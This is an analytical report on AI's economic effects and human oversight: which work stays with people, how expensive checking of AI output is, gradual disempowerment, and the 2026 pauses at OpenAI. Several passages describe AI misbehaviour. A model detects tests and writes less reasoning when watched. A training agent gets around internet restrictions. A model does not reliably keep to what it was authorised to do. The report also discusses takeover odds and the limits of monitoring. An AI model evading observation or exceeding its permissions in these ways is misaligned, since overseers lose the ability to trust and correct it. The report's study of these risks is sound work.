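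Coey (2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI companies to disagreement about weak links. This fits a survey in which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

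Deciding what to work on can also be a weak link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide which calculations to do and which hypotheses to test. This will remain true unless AI learns research taste, which Anthropic expects it to do.

### Work that may stay with people

The economist Daniel Susskind assumes that machines do every economically useful task more productively than people, and gives three reasons why some work might still be left for humans.

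One is comparative advantage, which he calls a "general equilibrium" limit. It leaves people a productive role, but he agrees that it doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. In some of his own models, people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks until their pay falls to zero.

Another reason is that customers may prefer a human. They may admire a hand-carved statue because a person carved it, or enjoy watching someone reach the limits of human ability, as chess fans do. Or they may want someone who actually feels sympathy for them, which a dying patient might value more than expert advice. But Susskind doubts that these preferences are absolute. A patient who prefers a human doctor may change her mind if the machine is much more likely to save her life, and some people may come to prefer art made by machines.

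People may also believe that a human ought to do certain work, such as sentencing a criminal or deciding whether to fire a weapon. Humans would then keep making these decisions, though a judge who really decides has to understand the case, which takes time. Susskind points out that the reason for the belief matters. Someone who wants human judges for their fairness should give them up once machines are fairer, while someone who thinks only a person has the right to judge another can keep human judges however good the machines become, but has to accept the extra mistakes.

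Benzell gives an example of a human role that AI seems unable to take over, however much it improves. In a Jewish ceremony for a firstborn son, the parents pay five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the hereditary priestly family. Fradkin replied that he could easily imagine a virtual kohen collecting the money. Benzell answered that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

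## Checking and deciding as the remaining human role

Many people expect humans in every field to keep a role like that of the rabbi in Benzell's example, who does no technical work but decides whether a virtual priest counts. Machines would do the work, and people would check the results and decide what happens next. Checking is a productive role because its value lies in the errors people catch, while choosing what to do is a deciding role.

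### Loh's argument

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, expects AI to create more work than people can do. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, replies to economists who thought mathematicians should adapt and give up control of their field. His argument is meant to hold for every occupation:

1. Humans should help humanity flourish. Loh calls this an axiom and grants that not everyone accepts it.
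2. No intelligent species has ever handed control of its own future to a far less capable one.
3. People must therefore keep the lead in every field. It's fine for a car to go faster than its driver can run, but not faster than she can steer.
4. Modern AI is a tangle of artificial neurons, not a list of instructions that somebody wrote, and it has already hacked other systems. So every point of control, from banking to drinking water, needs a human expert in charge.
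5. There are far more of these points than experts, so AI creates more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them.
6. Control points without a person fail. AI companies will then slow to a speed that human overseers can match, either by choice or because disasters leave them no alternative.

The axiom, the need for human leadership and the need for an expert at every control point are claims about what ought to happen. The predictions of a surplus of jobs and a slowdown follow only if people act on those claims. A water company's customers might be much safer if an engineer watched over its AI systems, but the job exists only if the company pays for it. Loh acknowledges this by limiting his conclusion to industries that commit to the axiom, but he doesn't explain why a company would keep that commitment once a rival saves money by hiring nobody to oversee its AI.

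The number of jobs also depends on how many more decisions need checking because of AI. A city's water supply, for example, has about as many pumps and valves as before, however good the software that runs them.

The prediction of a slowdown leaves out a third possibility, that unstaffed control points fail now and then and nobody slows down. Companies have put up with data breaches for decades without giving up computers. A disaster would force a slowdown only if people could trace it to AI, found it bad enough to act on, and were still able to act.

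### Governing someone more capable

Loh quotes a possible exception to his observation about species. Geoffrey Hinton said in his Nobel interview that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she has the authority to decide where they live and whether it may play with scissors. The baby can influence her because evolution gave parents a strong wish to look after their children. If developers managed to give AI systems a similar wish, people might be very well cared for but decide almost nothing.

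Voters and boards are a better model of authority. They show that people don't necessarily lose control when someone else is better at the work. Voters choose the ministers who command generals, and a hospital board with no surgeons on it can dismiss the chief surgeon. The board can look at how many patients died, ask another surgeon for an opinion and stop the chief surgeon's salary.

The comparison between a hospital board overseeing a surgeon and people overseeing AI gets weaker as AI gets stronger. The surgeon isn't vastly more intelligent than the board, and she needs her salary and the cooperation of nurses who would probably obey the board. An AI system might need neither the salary nor the cooperation. The second opinion on its work would also come from another AI system.

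Neither example strictly contradicts Loh, since babies, mothers, voters and generals are all human. But his observation rests on very little evidence. Humans are the only species we know of that could have considered handing over its future, so "zero examples" mostly means that humans haven't handed theirs to a less capable species, such as chimpanzees. No species before us has designed a more capable one, either. The observation does support a narrower worry, that people who hand control to a far more capable system shouldn't count on getting it back.

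McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that people would lose control as organisations give it away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. By his definition, control requires someone who can notice when something is badly wrong, object to it, halt the system and undo what it did, and who stands to lose something by staying silent. A bank employee who has to approve 200 AI-written loan decisions an hour has 18 seconds for each, so she doesn't have control in this sense, even if her name is on every letter.

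McKee wants each consequential decision to have a named person behind it and a supervisor with the authority to stop it. He also wants companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it.

### What happens when checking stays expensive

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu base a model on the difference between doing work and checking it. They assume that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as compute gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. Most of the value of AI then depends on how much of its output people can check.

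In a hypothetical example, an AI system writes engineering reports for $1,000 each. Every year, the cost per report halves and the number of reports doubles. Checking a report takes an engineer two hours and costs $200, and the firm's engineers have 1,000 hours a year for checking.

| Years from now | Cost of writing a report | Cost of checking it | Checking as a share of the total | Reports written in the year | Share the engineers can check |
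|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $200 | 17% | 500 | 100% |
| 5 | $31 | $200 | 86% | 16,000 | 3% |
| 10 | $1 | $200 | 99.5% | 512,000 | 0.1% |

After ten years, writing a report costs a thousandth of what it did, but writing and checking one still costs about a sixth of what it did, because the cost of checking has fallen much less. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to money instead of time.

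Catalini and colleagues sort all work by these two costs. The examples here are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": a short piece of code | "Runaway Risk Zone": a year-long project run by AI agents |
| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": fitting a kitchen | "Pure Tacit Zone": sensing whom to trust in a negotiation |

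The dangerous work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and the model implies that such work will keep growing. Companies will be tempted to use the results unchecked. If one report in a hundred contains a serious error that a check would catch, a $200 check pays for itself only when an error costs the firm more than $20,000. If customers and strangers bear three-quarters of the harm, the firm has no financial reason to check until the total harm from an error exceeds $80,000. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies pay for the damage their AI systems do. Such rules would also create some of the jobs Loh expects, and this is a better reason to expect those jobs than an axiom.

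People can sometimes save time by checking work without reading all of it. Lean lets mathematicians trust a proof that is far too long to read, provided they can check the statement it proves. Engineers can also check a sample. If they pick 300 reports at random and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a hundred is wrong, whether the firm wrote 16,000 reports or 512,000.

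Sampling is bad at catching rare disasters, and it fails if a system behaves differently when it is being watched. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading it.

Chess gives a more basic reason to doubt the human role in checking. Correspondence players have days to examine each of the engine's moves and still seem to improve almost none of them. In the model, checking may be slow, but it works. If people can't see the errors however long they look, their time is no longer a bottleneck, because spending more of it doesn't help. They could still check what depends on their own wishes, such as whether a correct report answers the question they meant to ask. Someone also has to accept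 liability if the report turns out to be wrong, but that takes money and legal standing more than expertise, so it might employ very few people.

### Fewer experts and shared blind spots

Catalini and colleagues warn that the supply of good checkers may shrink just as demand for them grows, because people become experts by doing routine work for years and AI is taking over that work. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

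The shortage would take a long time to show. A profession of 1,000 experts who each spend ten years as a junior and then 30 as an expert needs about 33 newly qualified people a year to stay the same size. If firms halve their hiring of juniors, the number of experts doesn't change for ten years, because earlier recruits are still qualifying. Then it falls by about 17 a year, reaching 750 experts 25 years after the cut and 500 after 40. The firms save on salaries from the first month, so they have little reason to worry until experts are already scarce, and replacements then take ten years to train.

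Senior staff may also make themselves unnecessary. A tax adviser who writes down how she spots a suspicious claim is producing training data for the system that will replace her. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse" and point out that writing down this knowledge can be rational for each expert.

Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to help people reach mastery sooner by letting them practise on simulated cases, as pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience. Chess grandmasters have learned new ideas from AlphaZero, which suggests that training with AI can work even at the top of a field. But somebody still has to pay for the practice, and a firm that trains a junior for five years may lose her to a competitor that does no training.

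The other warning is that an AI checker may miss the same faults as the AI it checks. Suppose 2 percent of an AI system's reports contain a fault, and a second system catches 95 percent of faults. If the two systems fail independently, one report in a thousand goes out with a fault. But if half of the faults come from a blind spot that both systems share, the checker misses all of those and 5 percent of the rest, so about one report in a hundred goes out with a fault. A firm that assumed independence would underestimate its fault rate by a factor of about ten.

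Human reviewers also share blind spots, especially if they studied the same textbooks. The remedy in both cases is to use checkers that work differently from each other, as the volunteers did when they ran several independent programs on the Riemann proof. This is harder with language models because they learn from much of the same text.

### When firms and states no longer need people's work

Even if people could check AI's work perfectly, companies and governments would still need a reason to act on what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they do so today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and governments need people to do the work. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP in the United States.

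States also need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out his orders, which limits how badly he can treat their families. Kulveit and colleagues link this dependence to the spread of public schooling and political rights, because governments needed educated workers and willing soldiers.

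Their argument is that AI removes the dependence little by little:

- Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that insist on human oversight, and states face similar pressure from other states.
- As wages lose importance, governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from ordinary people.
- Automated police and armies make governments less afraid of a revolt, or of soldiers who refuse to shoot.
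- Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law is.

None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone or plan a takeover. A general strike is a serious threat to a government when 60 of every 100 dollars it collects depend on people's work, but if only one dollar does, the government can wait until the strikers run out of food.

Oil states are the closest existing example. Governments that live off oil revenue need less from their citizens, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the usual remedy for workers' falling share of income, taxing the owners of AI and distributing the money. The tax would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one, because people would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

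Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have little say in where the economy goes. In the absolute case, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these more profitably. The mechanism makes the relative case fairly plausible. The absolute case also requires governments to stop protecting people's basic needs.

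Pensioners are a reason to doubt that political influence depends so heavily on work. They do little paid work and few could fight in a war, yet governments in rich democracies take great care not to offend them, because they vote. Norway is still a democracy despite its enormous oil revenue. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to retire themselves. Both examples suggest that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but neither shows what happens when a state needs almost nobody.

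Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this one leave out society's reaction. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. In his view, people in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, as if their present attitudes would never change, which this report calls projection.

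Jedlička expects people to react before very advanced AI arrives. The expectation alone could lead to mass movements, bans or open conflict, much as customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. He calls such a break a "social singularity". The timing matters because people have the most power to resist while companies and states still need their work. For example, a strike by programmers would do far more damage this year than once they are no longer needed.

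His criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that anyone who resisted would lose out to those who didn't. That answer is convincing for an army facing an automated enemy, but much less so for courts or schools, because keeping human judges is unlikely to make a country lose a war. Resistance could therefore succeed in some institutions and fail in others. It could also end badly, since Jedlička gives reasons to expect a wider range of futures, but not better ones.

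### Who slowed AI down in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI showed that people can still interrupt an AI project. It paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Rodriguez says the company wanted to tighten security and run more safety tests because Astra was so good at hacking.

OpenAI began to release Astra in early September, although Rodriguez reports that the testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with testing and use that involved tools. A week later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI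 model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, that model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's managers clearly pass the removal test, because without them the training would have continued and the new model would probably have come out in October. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for AI development is a later example of the same authority. But in September OpenAI's managers had to decide about Astra without knowing whether it was safe, because the tests couldn't establish that. People may therefore still have the power to decide when they no longer have the information they need to decide well.

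Very few people hold this power. One is Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs safety and security across the company (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In lectures in November, speaking only for himself, he said that AI development should probably slow down now. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. About two-thirds of Americans also think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez, but they have no comparable way to act on that view.

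Even a company's leaders control only that company. In a July letter reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to set a common pace, but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

Competition may mean that nobody decides how fast AI develops, even though people make every one of these decisions. Two companies may both be better off if they both slow down than if they race. But if only one slows down, it loses customers, investors and researchers to the other, and the most advanced AI improves almost as quickly. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules allow it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

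An international agreement could change that, but it might not hold for long. Overcoming Bias' *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, with a range from threefold to thirtyfold. At tenfold, something that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. Across the full range, the same drop would take between two and a little over six years. Regulators who wanted to limit systems of a given ability would soon have to watch many more countries and companies, and eventually ordinary computers.

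Limiting only the most powerful systems at any time would help at first, but if the rules held those systems back, more and more developers would catch up with the limit and need watching too. This is a weaker objection to a pause of a year or two, which might give people time to improve their tests, but it is a serious problem for Loh, because a slowdown to the speed of human overseers would have to last as long as humans do the overseeing.
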